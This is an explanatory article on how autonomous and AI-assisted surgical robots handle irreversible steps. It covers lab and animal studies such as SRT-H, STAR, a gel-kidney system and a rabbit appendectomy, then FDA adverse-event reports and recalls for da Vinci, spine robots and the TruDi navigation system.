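Bone keeps its shape while a robot mills it, so a surgeon can approve all the cuts in advance. Soft organs such as the bowel, gallbladder and kidney stretch when an instrument pulls on them and change shape with every cut, so a robot operating on its own has to choose at least some of its movements during the operation. Researchers have tested such robots on artificial organs, on organs from dead animals and, in a few cases, on live animals. Most of the newer robots use trained AI models, so unlike Mako and ROBODOC, they provide some evidence about how well an AI handles an irreversible step.

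### SRT-H

The best-known example is SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to carry out the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal with a da Vinci robot.

The system consists of two trained models, which engineers call policies. The high-level policy produces instructions in words, and the low-level policy turns them into movements of the arms. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, describes the cycle:

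1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the main surgical camera.
2. It outputs the next task (for example, placing the second clip on the left tube), a corrective instruction (for example, moving the right arm to the right) and a correction flag, which is either true or false.
3. If the flag is false, the low-level policy receives the task. If the flag is true, it receives the corrective instruction instead.
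4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the instruments, and produces about two seconds of movement.

Because the instructions are in words, a person can both read and give them. Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training* mentions spoken corrections, such as telling the robot to move its left arm slightly to the left.

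*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders and lasts about 20 hours. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident steered the robot. In some recordings, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. The correction flag was true for these recordings and false for the ordinary ones, so the system could learn when to switch.

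A person can cut a duct only once, so the assistants practised on each gallbladder with clips that did not lock and scissors that they did not fully close. They made the real cut only in the last repetition. The team then edited the recorded blade positions to show the scissors closing fully. Most of the cutting examples therefore show a person stopping just short of the cut, with the final movement added by computer. They contain plenty about how to approach a tube, but very little about how tissue behaves as the blades close.

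In the test, SRT-H completed the whole sequence on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been in its training data. Eight successes are too few to rule out a failure rate that no surgeon would accept. The title of Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) slightly overstates the robot's independence. People loaded each clip and changed the tools while the robot paused, though no one corrected its movements.

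Kim and colleagues also compared the robot with an expert surgeon. The robot moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The team had modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers movement and speed, but does not show which of the two cuts more safely.

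The team removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered, a method called ablation. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists four reduced versions: one without corrective instructions, one without the cameras on the instruments, one without a later round of training on language corrections, and one with a single policy in place of two. Kim and colleagues found that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. This result is more useful than the perfect score because it concerns what the robot does after it has gone wrong.

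### A clip applier around both tubes

One of the team's videos shows the clip applier reaching for the cystic duct and the artery beside it at the same time. The high-level policy issues a correction, and the applier moves so that it will clip only one. Two other videos show the applier overshooting its target and the grasper missing the gallbladder, and the robot corrects both mistakes.

This worked because nothing permanent had happened yet. An open clip applier in the wrong place has done no damage, and moving it a few millimetres undoes the error. The robot can also try more than once. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right corrective instruction, from 18 possible kinds of movement, 70% of the time. If the tries were independent, three in a row would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a confusing view would probably cause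 several wrong choices in a row, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

Once a clip closes, SRT-H has less chance than a surgeon to recover from a mistake. A surgeon who notices a misplaced clip can usually remove it, so the commit point for the patient is still the cut. But none of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's training data involves removing a clip, and a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me" cannot open one that has locked. The correct response to a badly placed clip would be to stop and call for help before cutting, because the robot cannot repair a tube cut by mistake.

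Scissors can close in less than a second, well before the high-level policy's next update. Like ArthroCut, SRT-H therefore needs a separate, faster check. SRT-H's check should keep the jaws open around the tube until it has a clear result.

To catch an error like the applier's reach for both tubes, a surgeon would have to confirm the action once the open jaws are in position and visible on the screen. SRT-H already stops earlier than that, before every clip so that a person can load it and before every cut so that a person can fit the scissors. Adding a confirmation at these pauses would be easy and take almost no time, but the applier reached for both tubes after such a pause, on its way to the target. The surgeon would have approved the correct task before the error happened.

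The correction flag's 95% accuracy is also hard to interpret because it combines false alarms, which delay the operation by a few seconds, with missed mistakes, which could injure the patient's bile duct. If only one moment in ten called for a correction, a flag that never signaled one would be right 90% of the time. The useful number would be the share of mistakes that the flag missed in the last seconds before a clip or cut.

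### Seventeen steps in a row

The sequence has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder once, then places three clips and makes one cut on each of the two tubes. The other eight tasks are returns to its starting position, one after each clip or cut.

If each task succeeds with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that all 17 succeed is

P = p^17

With p = 0.99, P is about 0.84, so about one operation in six would fail even though the robot was 99% reliable at every task. The formula treats task failures as independent, which is a simplification. If failures cluster in a few patients with difficult anatomy, more operations succeed than the formula predicts, but those patients face a much higher risk.

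Recovery changes the result considerably. Let f be the chance that a task goes wrong at first, and r the share of those mistakes that the robot corrects. Then

P = (1 − f × (1 − r))^17

If the first-time error rate f is 4% and the robot can't correct its mistakes, 50% of operations succeed. If it corrects nine mistakes out of ten, 93% succeed. This is the best argument for the SRT-H design, since reducing the first-time error rate to 0.4% through better training would probably be much harder.

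But the formula assumes that the robot can correct a mistake in any task. If it can't correct a wrong cut, r is zero for the two cuts, and the success rate falls from 93% to 87%. The cuts then cause more than half of all failures. If a surgeon's attention is limited, a designer should reserve it for the cuts and let the robot handle missed grasps by itself.

### The anatomy that people prepared

SRT-H's training did not cover the usual cause of serious bile duct injuries, mistaking one duct for another. Before each recording session, people dissected the tissue to reach the critical view of safety. Hansen and colleagues also left out about 10% of the tissues because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched.

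The instructions refer to a left tube, typically the cystic duct, and a right tube, typically the artery. In a patient where the two are reversed, a robot could follow its instructions perfectly and still be wrong about what it was cutting. The correction system might not help, because both policies use images from the same endoscope, and a view that makes the wrong tube look like the correct one could cause both to make the same mistake. SRT-H's recoveries corrected its reach and grip, and the test did not include a case where one tube was mistaken for the other.

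Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have begun to work on unusual anatomy in *SurgVIL*. They trained models to cut with curved scissors, using 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder and 700 video clips in which software had estimated the scissors' movements. They then tested the models on ordinary pig gallbladders and on abnormal ones, in which the duct and artery had swapped sides or were not fully dissected. Adding the videos substantially improved performance outside the conditions of the artificial gallbladder. However, the estimated scissor positions were off by 9.5 mm on average, more than enough to reach the wrong tube, so the team gave these estimates less weight in training than the exact labels. In all the tests, the clips were in place before the robot began, so a person had still chosen where to cut.

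### STAR

An earlier robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), sewed two ends of bowel together. In 2016 it did so in a live pig, but through a large incision and with significant guidance from people, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 a newer version operated on four live pigs through small incisions, but it needed special markers on the tissue and followed a predetermined plan. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, one of the developers of SRT-H, compared this approach to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

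With the 2022 version, the operator chose among stitching plans the software had generated, and the robot then placed the stitches under supervision. This is close to Level 3 on Yang's scale, and the operator could see where every stitch would go before the needle entered the bowel. SRT-H produces no such plan for a surgeon to approve, because its low-level policy works out only the next two seconds of movement. This leaves it free to react, which makes it good at recovering, but it also means a surgeon cannot inspect its cuts in advance.

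Sewing is harder than clipping or cutting, but its mistakes are easier to correct. A surgeon can replace a misplaced stitch, though this takes time and leaves an extra needle hole. *SutureBot* (2025) describes SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing, and mentions a system that completed only half of its suturing attempts even in simulation. The dexterity a step requires therefore doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Closing a pair of scissors is one of the easiest movements for a robot to learn, yet the cut is one of the few steps in SRT-H's procedure that can't be reversed.

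### Removing kidney tumours from gel models

A mistake can be corrected only if someone or something notices it, and in cancer surgery that often does not happen in time. A surgeon who removes a kidney tumour also takes a thin layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin. A surgeon who accidentally cuts into the tumour may not know until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may have spread.

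In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) argue against using a system like SRT-H because such systems rely on detecting and correcting errors, and errors in partial nephrectomy are often invisible and permanent. They instead built a robot that requests approval before every cut.

The team cast artificial kidneys from a water-based gel, using scans of four real patients. For each patient, they also trained a model in simulation to estimate where the hidden tumour and its margin lie from the visible surface alone. The robot photographs the surface with a depth camera, the model makes its estimate, and planning software displays a proposed cut on a screen. If a human supervisor approves, the robot makes the cut with an electric needle. Otherwise, it takes a new picture and plans again. A second arm with a suction cup gradually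 lifts the tumour as the cuts go deeper.

The team compared this method with a version that took only one picture, at the start, and with a surgeon working by hand.

| | Robot, new picture before each cut | Robot, one picture at the start | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours removed with a clean margin | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Thinnest point of the margin, on average | 2.2 mm | not measurable | 0.6 mm |
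| Average time | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

Like ROBODOC, the robot that took one picture worked from a plan that it never updated. It cut into three tumours, and the supervisor halted the fourth attempt because the needle came too close to the suction cup. The suction had stretched the gel, so the tumour was no longer where the plan placed it. A person watched all four attempts but could not stop the robot from cutting into the three tumours. Soft material changes shape during a procedure, so a plan soon becomes inaccurate after a surgeon approves it.

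The eight successful operations involved 77 cuts, and a single bad one would have spoiled the operation. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, or about once for every four cuts. Two operations needed no new plans and one needed eight. Usually the supervisor had noticed that the computer's picture of the kidney did not match the real one, because the software had wrongly labelled part of the background as kidney. In a separate test, leaving out the step that cleans up the edges of the image raised the average error in the tumour's position from about 2 mm to 13 mm, more than twice the planned margin of 6 mm.

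That is good evidence that confirmation can be more than a formality. The catch rate is unknown, because nobody determined how many of the 20 rejected plans would have cut into a tumour. These errors were also visible on the screen, which made them easier for the supervisor to catch. A tumour three millimetres deeper than the model estimated would have looked normal from above, both to the supervisor and in the camera image.

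Asking also took time. The team operated twice on one of the kidney models, making the same number of cuts each time. The run with one new plan took 593 seconds and the run with eight took 1,057, or about 66 seconds for each extra plan. Problems with the suction cup may account for some of the extra time, since it lost its grip three times on this model and a person had to reattach it. In real operations of this kind, surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood supply, so every added minute is bad for the patient.

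Besides the approval step, an assistant could cut the power to the needle, and the supervisor could halt the arms from the computer. The needle moved at 2 mm per second, so Kilmer and colleagues calculate that a supervisor would have about three seconds to react as it crossed the 6 mm margin. But at the thinnest points of the actual margins, a needle that turned towards the tumour would have reached it in about one second.

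### What an organ on a table leaves out

Neither the gallbladders nor the gel kidneys could bleed. Bleeding hides the tissue the robot must identify and can force a surgeon to act before the view is clear. The SRT-H team tested the robot with red dye, and it still performed well although its training had not included that appearance. The dye changed the colour of the scene, but it did not keep flowing and hide its source, as blood from a cut artery can. The kidney system was not designed to control bleeding either, which Kilmer and colleagues list as future work.

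The organs also kept still. In SRT-H's training set-up, a third robotic arm held the gallbladder in position and the endoscope did not move. In a living animal, breathing moves the abdominal organs and the abdominal wall through which the instruments pass. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two pig operations in which surgeons steered humanoid robots. Breathing and slight drift of the robots' bases shifted the points around which the instruments pivot, which was one reason for the recalibrations. SRT-H plans about two seconds of movement at a time, and a single breath could move the duct in that time.

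The most important thing these bench experiments lack is a patient. They count as successful if the clips and cuts are in the right places when the robot stops. That measure doesn't account for a bile leak three days later or a burn that weakens the wall of a duct. A mistake ruins only a pig gallbladder, so the team can let the robot continue and see whether it recovers. A surgeon overseeing an operation on a patient would probably have intervened as soon as the clip applier reached for both tubes, so nobody would have learned whether the robot could correct itself.

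Most research on robotic assistants has also been done outside living bodies. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, mostly by moving the camera. Of these, 62% used artificial models, 19% simulation and 19% organs outside the body. The review specifically looked for studies of these kinds, so its figures somewhat understate the work on live animals, but it describes most systems as still in pre-clinical development.

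### Live rabbits

A few teams have tested learned systems in living animals, usually on steps that a surgeon can undo. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), for example, a trained model reached for a pig's bowel, grasped it and pulled it aside while a person controlled another instrument. If the grip is poor, the robot can let go and try again.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most advanced test on living tissue so far. The system removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, and made the cut itself with an electrically heated instrument. The researchers believe this was the first time a learned model had activated such an instrument inside a living animal.

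The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits. They trained a model on these recordings, then let it control two robotic arms in four other rabbits. Earlier practice on dead rabbits reduced the model's prediction errors when the team used only a quarter of the recordings from live rabbits, but made almost no difference when they used half or more. This is a reason to doubt that good results on organs outside the body will carry over to patients.

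In each operation the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their positions and handed over control. The robot then worked for 15 to 34 seconds, from approaching the appendix to cutting it. The surgeon could take over at any moment but did not touch the instruments in the three successful runs. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over one arm with its joints close to their limits. A simple safety program stopped the arm before the model could move it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

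The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the model which phase of the operation it was in: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. Another trained model originally identified the phase, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, wrong phase information reduced the share of runs in which the robot safely lifted the appendix and closed its jaws in the right place from 81% to 25%, so the surgeon's key press made a real contribution. It also worked much like a confirmation just before the irreversible step, because the model began to cut only when the surgeon selected that phase.

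The same simulations showed that picking the version of the model that best imitated the surgeon would have meant picking one of the least safe. As the team retrained more of the model's image-processing layers, the model predicted the surgeon's recorded movements slightly more accurately, but the share of runs in which it pushed an instrument dangerously far off line rose from 6% to 69%.

The robot could switch on the current only if the model's signal exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and a switch under the operator's control permitted it. When testing the model on recordings, the team set a much stricter limit on firing at the wrong time (5%) than on failing to fire (30%). This was the right priority because a robot that fails to fire can try again. In the three successful operations, the jaws were closed whenever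 the current was on. However, none of the automatic conditions checks what is between the jaws, so if the robot had gripped a loop of bowel instead of the appendix, only the surgeon could have stopped it.

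## Surgical robot failures reported to the US regulator

Tests on a few organs and animals cannot show how surgical robots fail in everyday use. The main public record of such failures in the United States is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of reports on medical device problems. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

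In most of the reports on surgical robots, a surgeon controlled the robot and no AI decided where to cut. The reports are therefore evidence about the motors, displays, alarms and stop functions that an AI-controlled robot would also need, but not about how well an AI recognises a duct or a tumour.

### Reports about the da Vinci

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) counted 66,651 MAUDE reports about Intuitive Surgical's remote-controlled da Vinci robot from January 2015 to June 2025. Surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations in that time, so there were about 420 reports per 100,000 operations.

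| Reported event | Reports per 100,000 operations | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 55.2 | 8,800 |
| Death | 3.1 | 490 |
| Conversion (the surgeon finishes by another method) | 21.8 | 3,500 |
| Abandoned operation | 2.1 | 330 |

About 86% of the reports describe a malfunction without an injury or death.

A report of a death does not mean that the robot caused the death. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) read 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012. The people who filed them attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks and complications of surgery, ten to the patient's medical history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports gave no cause. By contrast, 254 of 410 injury reports involved a device malfunction.

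### What went wrong with the machines

Alemzadeh and colleagues also sorted a larger set of 10,624 reports, from 2000 to 2013, by type of malfunction. A report could fall into more than one category. The robots have changed since then, so the study is now mainly useful as history, but it gives more detail than later counts about how surgical teams responded to malfunctions.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Conversions |
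|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

In a system error, the robot detects a fault it cannot correct and stops for safety, and the team must either restart it or continue without it. System errors and picture problems together made up only 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 82% of restarts and 59% of conversions. System errors usually changed how the team operated and only occasionally resulted in a reported injury. Injuries were much more common with arcing, which can burn tissue before anyone notices it.

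The consequences of a fault also depend on when it appears. Teams discovered 1,019 malfunctions before the operation started, and they postponed or converted only 22 of those operations.

One report about a chest or heart operation shows that a patient can still be harmed after a robot stops. An electronic component failed and put the robot into an error state that the team could not clear. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of converting the operation. The procedure became very long, the carbon dioxide that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues count inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures among the causes. A robot's safe state therefore has to include a next step that the surgical team has practised.

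The category "unintended operation" includes movements that the surgeon did not command, instruments that switched on or off by themselves, and instruments that did not work. Although the name suggests a robot acting on its own, none of these faults involved a decision by the machine, and even a robot at Level 0 can move without a command.

### Spine robots

Most robots for spine surgery use an arm to hold a guide along a planned line. The surgeon drills along the guide and places a screw in the vertebra. An inaccurate guide can send the screw towards a nerve or a blood vessel.

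*Spine robots' hidden costs*, a Becker's article, summarises a study from the January 2026 issue of *The Spine Journal*. The study covered 812 reports to the FDA about the Mazor X robot and 534 about the Excelsius. Problems with precision made up 66.4% of the reported complications. Surgeons abandoned the robot in 34.4% of cases, and the average delay was 58.1 minutes.

The 34.4% is a share of reported failures, and the figure is far lower as a share of all operations. In *Accuracy Assessment of Planned Versus Actual Trajectories in Robotic-Assisted Spine Surgery*, surgeons abandoned the robot in 5 of 255 planned operations (2%). Orosz, Gum and colleagues (2026), in *Navigated Robotic Spine Surgery*, followed 787 operations for a year and attributed none of the adverse events during surgery to the robot. They linked later complications to it in 0.2% of the operations. All seven surgeons in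 that study had advanced experience with such systems, so other hospitals may do worse.

Some reports of imprecision describe robot errors that the surgeon caught before the commit point. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* (2023) examined 265 earlier reports and found 58 in which someone detected the imprecision before placing a screw. Hospitals that check their guides carefully will probably file more reports of this kind.

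### Limits of the reports

MAUDE's most obvious weakness is under-reporting. Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunction reports for 0.46% of operations, while studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3%. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, so the database depends heavily on what hospitals tell companies and which events the companies decide they have to report. According to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a commercial database's summary of a 2021 FDA inspection, Intuitive had failed to identify some reportable events.

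A report also does not by itself show that the device contributed to an injury, and a company can file one while denying that its device did, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The agency warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices. The rates from Hsieh and Huang are therefore best understood as a rough minimum for problems during da Vinci surgery, not as an estimate of how much harm the robot caused.

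In reports to the regulator's MAUDE database, the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had 29.9 times as many injuries and 6.2 times as many deaths per operation as the X and Xi models. The SP may be more dangerous, but surgeons may also use it for different operations or report problems with a newer machine more often. These explanations cannot be reliably separated using MAUDE data.

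The largest gap for studying autonomy is that MAUDE has no field for a device's level of autonomy or for whether it uses AI, although it has dozens of others, including the patient's weight and the age of the device. The closest field, "Operator of Device", records who was using the device, and its entry could be the same for a surgeon who guides every movement as for one who watches a robot mill bone. The form also has no separate field for the software version, although an update can change how much a robot does by itself. Anyone studying autonomy therefore has to look up each product and read the free text. Adding one field to record whether a person or the machine started the harmful movement would help a great deal.

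### The jump in 2025

The FDA's *TPLC* (Total Product Life Cycle) page counts reports for the class of device that includes the da Vinci and the Senhance. There were 10,898 in 2023, 12,872 in 2024, 49,305 in 2025 and 33,444 so far in 2026. The FDA gives no reason for the jump in 2025.

Growth in the number of operations can account for only a small part of the rise in reports. Intuitive expected the number of da Vinci operations to grow by 13% to 16% in 2025. If reports had also grown by 16%, there would have been about 14,900.

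Worn or damaged instruments may have contributed to the increase. Since 2021, 43,315 reports have carried the code for split, cut or torn material, and 9,108 the code for fraying. In December 2025 Intuitive recalled some older instruments after a rise in complaints about frayed or broken cables, according to an FDA recall notice. The FDA page does not break the codes down by year, so it does not show whether these problems account for the increase.

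A change in reporting seems more likely than a sudden fourfold decline in quality. Alemzadeh and colleagues link a sharp rise in reports of broken instruments after mid-2012 partly to a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices. The FDA's general guidance, in *Device Adverse Event Overview*, also attributes increases in total reports mainly to better reporting. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483* for an inspection in October and November 2025 describes how Intuitive failed to submit reports within the required 30 days. Late reports could have added to the 2025 total, but the inspection ended in November, so a response to it could explain only reports from the last weeks of the year.

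More than 88,000 of the roughly 114,000 reports since 2021 carry the code for no clinical signs or symptoms in the patient, so the jump in reports, whatever its cause, is not evidence of four times as many injuries. The jump does make long-term averages harder to interpret, including Hsieh and Huang's figure of 420 per 100,000 operations, which covers a period ending in mid-2025.

### Four recalls

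Each recall notice describes a particular fault, so the notices are more useful than totals for deciding what a machine should do by itself. A recall can mean repairing a product or updating its software, as well as removing it. The FDA uses Class I for the most serious recalls, where the device may cause serious injury or death, and Class II for less serious ones. Surgeons controlled the robots in all four cases below, and none of the notices mentions a fault in an AI model.

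| Recall | Class | Units | Reported harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SureForm 30 gray reload, March 2026 | I | Not stated | Four serious injuries and one death | Still under investigation in March 2026 |
| Senhance, September 2023 | I | 21 | None | Software design |
| da Vinci 5 viewer, December 2025 | II | 47 | None stated | Control of changes in the production process |
| da Vinci arms, November 2025 | II | 219 | None stated | Process control |

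### A stapler that reported a completed firing

A surgical stapler can close a blood vessel and cut it in one action. It places rows of staples on both sides of a line, and a blade cuts the tissue between them. The SureForm 30 is a stapler that works with the da Vinci surgical robot. Its gray reload is a cartridge of 2 mm staples for very thin tissue.

The FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* describes cases in which the da Vinci surgical robot reported a completed firing, but the stapler had cut a blood vessel without fully stapling it closed. The resulting bleeding could force surgeons to switch to open surgery.

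The notice does not explain how the system determines that a firing is complete. A stapler can measure how far its motor has moved and how much force it needed, but neither measurement shows directly that every staple has closed. If the SureForm relies on measurements like these, its message accurately described the mechanism but not the state of the blood vessel. In the Therac-25 radiation accidents of the 1980s, the screen also did not match what was happening to the patient.

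The surgeon had the completion message and the camera picture. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that all five events happened during the operation, so bleeding may have been the first clear sign of trouble. The completion message failed as a safeguard because it did not warn the surgeon that the vessel was open.

More careful checking by the surgeon can prevent only some stapler failures. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon can inspect the closed clips before cutting. With a stapler that seals and cuts in one action, the surgeon must commit before firing, when there are no closed staples to inspect. Asking the surgeon to confirm the firing would catch a stapler in the wrong place, but not a defective staple line. Catching a defective line before the cut would require an instrument that closes the staples, pauses, and cuts only after a check. Such an instrument would be slower and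 more complicated, and the check would still need a way to detect a gap of only 2 mm between staples.

The same message could be more dangerous with a robot that carries out a series of tasks by itself. If its software treats "firing complete" as permission to start the next task, it might release the vessel and move the camera away. A robot should check for bleeding before it does either.

### An arm that kept turning

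The FDA's *Asensus Surgical Inc. Recalls Senhance Surgical System Due to Malfunctions* describes how the system's Laparoscope Instrument Actuator kept rotating in one direction after the surgeon had disengaged the remote control.

The surgeon had given the correct signal to stop. The arm kept rotating after the disengagement, so the software had presumably registered the signal but the motor had not responded. Someone in the room could still press the emergency stop if they saw the arm turning. That is a weak safeguard, because a surgeon who has just disengaged the robot has good reason to look away from the screen, perhaps to talk to the assistant or wait for a new instrument.

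The robot therefore failed to stop when the operator let go. A hold-to-run pedal relies on the same safeguard, and it offers no protection if the software can keep the robot moving after the operator releases the pedal. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Asensus* (2023) lists software design as the cause, and version 2.7.5 of the software corrected the fault.

A simple independent monitor could catch this kind of fault by applying the brake whenever the joint moves while the surgeon's controls are disengaged. It would not need information about the anatomy. It should run separately from the program that drives the arm, so that a single software error cannot disable both.

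The FDA does not connect the fault with Senhance's automatic camera control, so the recall should not count as a failure of autonomous control.

### Instruments that stayed active without a picture

A da Vinci 5 surgeon looks into a viewer with two displays, one for each eye. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026), some viewers had outdated firmware, the display's built-in software. If one display failed, the surgeon lost depth perception but still saw a flat picture. If both failed, the surgeon could see nothing in the viewer, but the instruments still followed the hand controls.

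The surgeon had better information than the system in this case. The surgeon would notice at once that the picture was gone, but the system registered no fault and did not stop the instruments. It detected that the surgeon's head was still in the viewer, which normally means that the surgeon can see. The system lacked a safeguard to stop the instruments automatically when the picture was lost.

The instruments stop when the surgeon lifts their head from the viewer, which is a natural reaction to a blank screen. The danger is in the moment before the surgeon reacts. A surgeon moving an instrument at 20 mm per second who took half a second to react would move it 10 mm blindly, which is farther than the distance between many vital structures.

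After the robot stops, Intuitive's instructions call for an assistant beside the patient to use an external monitor to move the instruments to a safe place before the team restarts the system. The surgeon can also press the emergency stop at any time, which locks the arms. This is usually safe if the instruments are clear of tissue, but if one is pulling on a vessel or holding a needle halfway through the bowel, the team has to free it before the restart.

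Restarting a robot during surgery can itself put the patient at risk. *Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA to request a Class I recall of every da Vinci 5, alleging that power failures during surgery cause a long restart in which the surgeon loses the picture and control of the robot, and the abdomen may lose gas pressure. These are allegations, not FDA findings. But any robot with more independence needs a safe state that works even when the computer that would normally manage it has no power. Brakes that lock when the current fails, for example, can hold an arm still but cannot make it let go of tissue.

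### A failed test that nobody saw

The fourth recall concerns a check made outside the operating room. Each da Vinci arm contains a ball screw, a threaded shaft that converts the motor's rotation into straight movement along the line on which the instrument enters the patient. A bent or misaligned screw can eventually break. After several such failures, Intuitive began a repair programme in 2022 and introduced a test to identify screws likely to fail.

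The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) reports that the software did not tell service technicians whether an arm had passed or failed the test, so arms that failed stayed in use. In November 2025 Intuitive told customers to stop using the affected robots immediately. These robots included Xi and X models and a da Vinci 5, in hospitals across the United States and in 16 other countries and territories.

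The test had detected a sign of a problem, but the technician did not receive the result, and the surgeon who later used the arm had no reason to suspect a fault. Supervision during the operation would not have made up for the missed result, because a surgeon can react when a screw breaks but cannot see a slight bend inside the arm beforehand.

Under Intuitive's test, an arm stayed in service unless a technician vetoed it, and the software gave the technician no warning that a veto was needed. If the system had required a recorded pass before each arm could return to surgery, the same software error would have left robots idle, and technicians would have looked for the cause. That would have delayed some operations, perhaps including urgent ones, but it would have exposed the error quickly. The delay is worth accepting for a scheduled maintenance check, because a hospital can usually arrange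 another robot or method.

### Surgical devices with added AI

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined reports about medical devices that use AI. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons operate inside the nose and sinuses by showing the position of their instruments on a scan of the patient's head. TruDi is not a robot, and the surgeon makes every movement.

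Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before that. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

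Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events occurred, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

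Reports rose from eight before the change to at least 100 after it. The second period was longer, but the increase is still large, from about three reports a year to 25. But Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period, and if many more surgeons began to use TruDi, reports would have increased without any change in its accuracy. Lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one event. The two strokes are not fully independent evidence, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

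There is also some doubt about which part of the system allegedly failed. Acclarent described the AI as a tool that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports concern the instrument's position, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. An error in matching the patient to the scan could produce the same wrong position without involving the AI. The 2021 update may instead have disturbed the tracking. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the software version, a record of which features were on, and the positions shown on screen during the operation.

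Reuters also looked beyond surgery and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 devices with AI. Of these, 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The 1,401 reports can include faults unrelated to AI, such as a flat battery or a broken cable, so they are not a count of AI failures. Some software problems may also be missing from the 115 because the person reporting did not suspect the software.

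The manufacturers' replies show that individual reports are hard to interpret. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that its device had missed only one abnormal event, and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the incidents to the way data was displayed rather than to the AI, but declined to explain each one in full. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, mislabelled body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

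Recall data are somewhat stronger evidence, because a company has to identify a problem before it recalls a device. Reuters cites a study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 devices with AI to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of FDA authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The study does not show that AI caused each recall, but early recalls are a reason to watch new devices closely in their first year, particularly since most devices with AI do not have to be tested on patients before sale.

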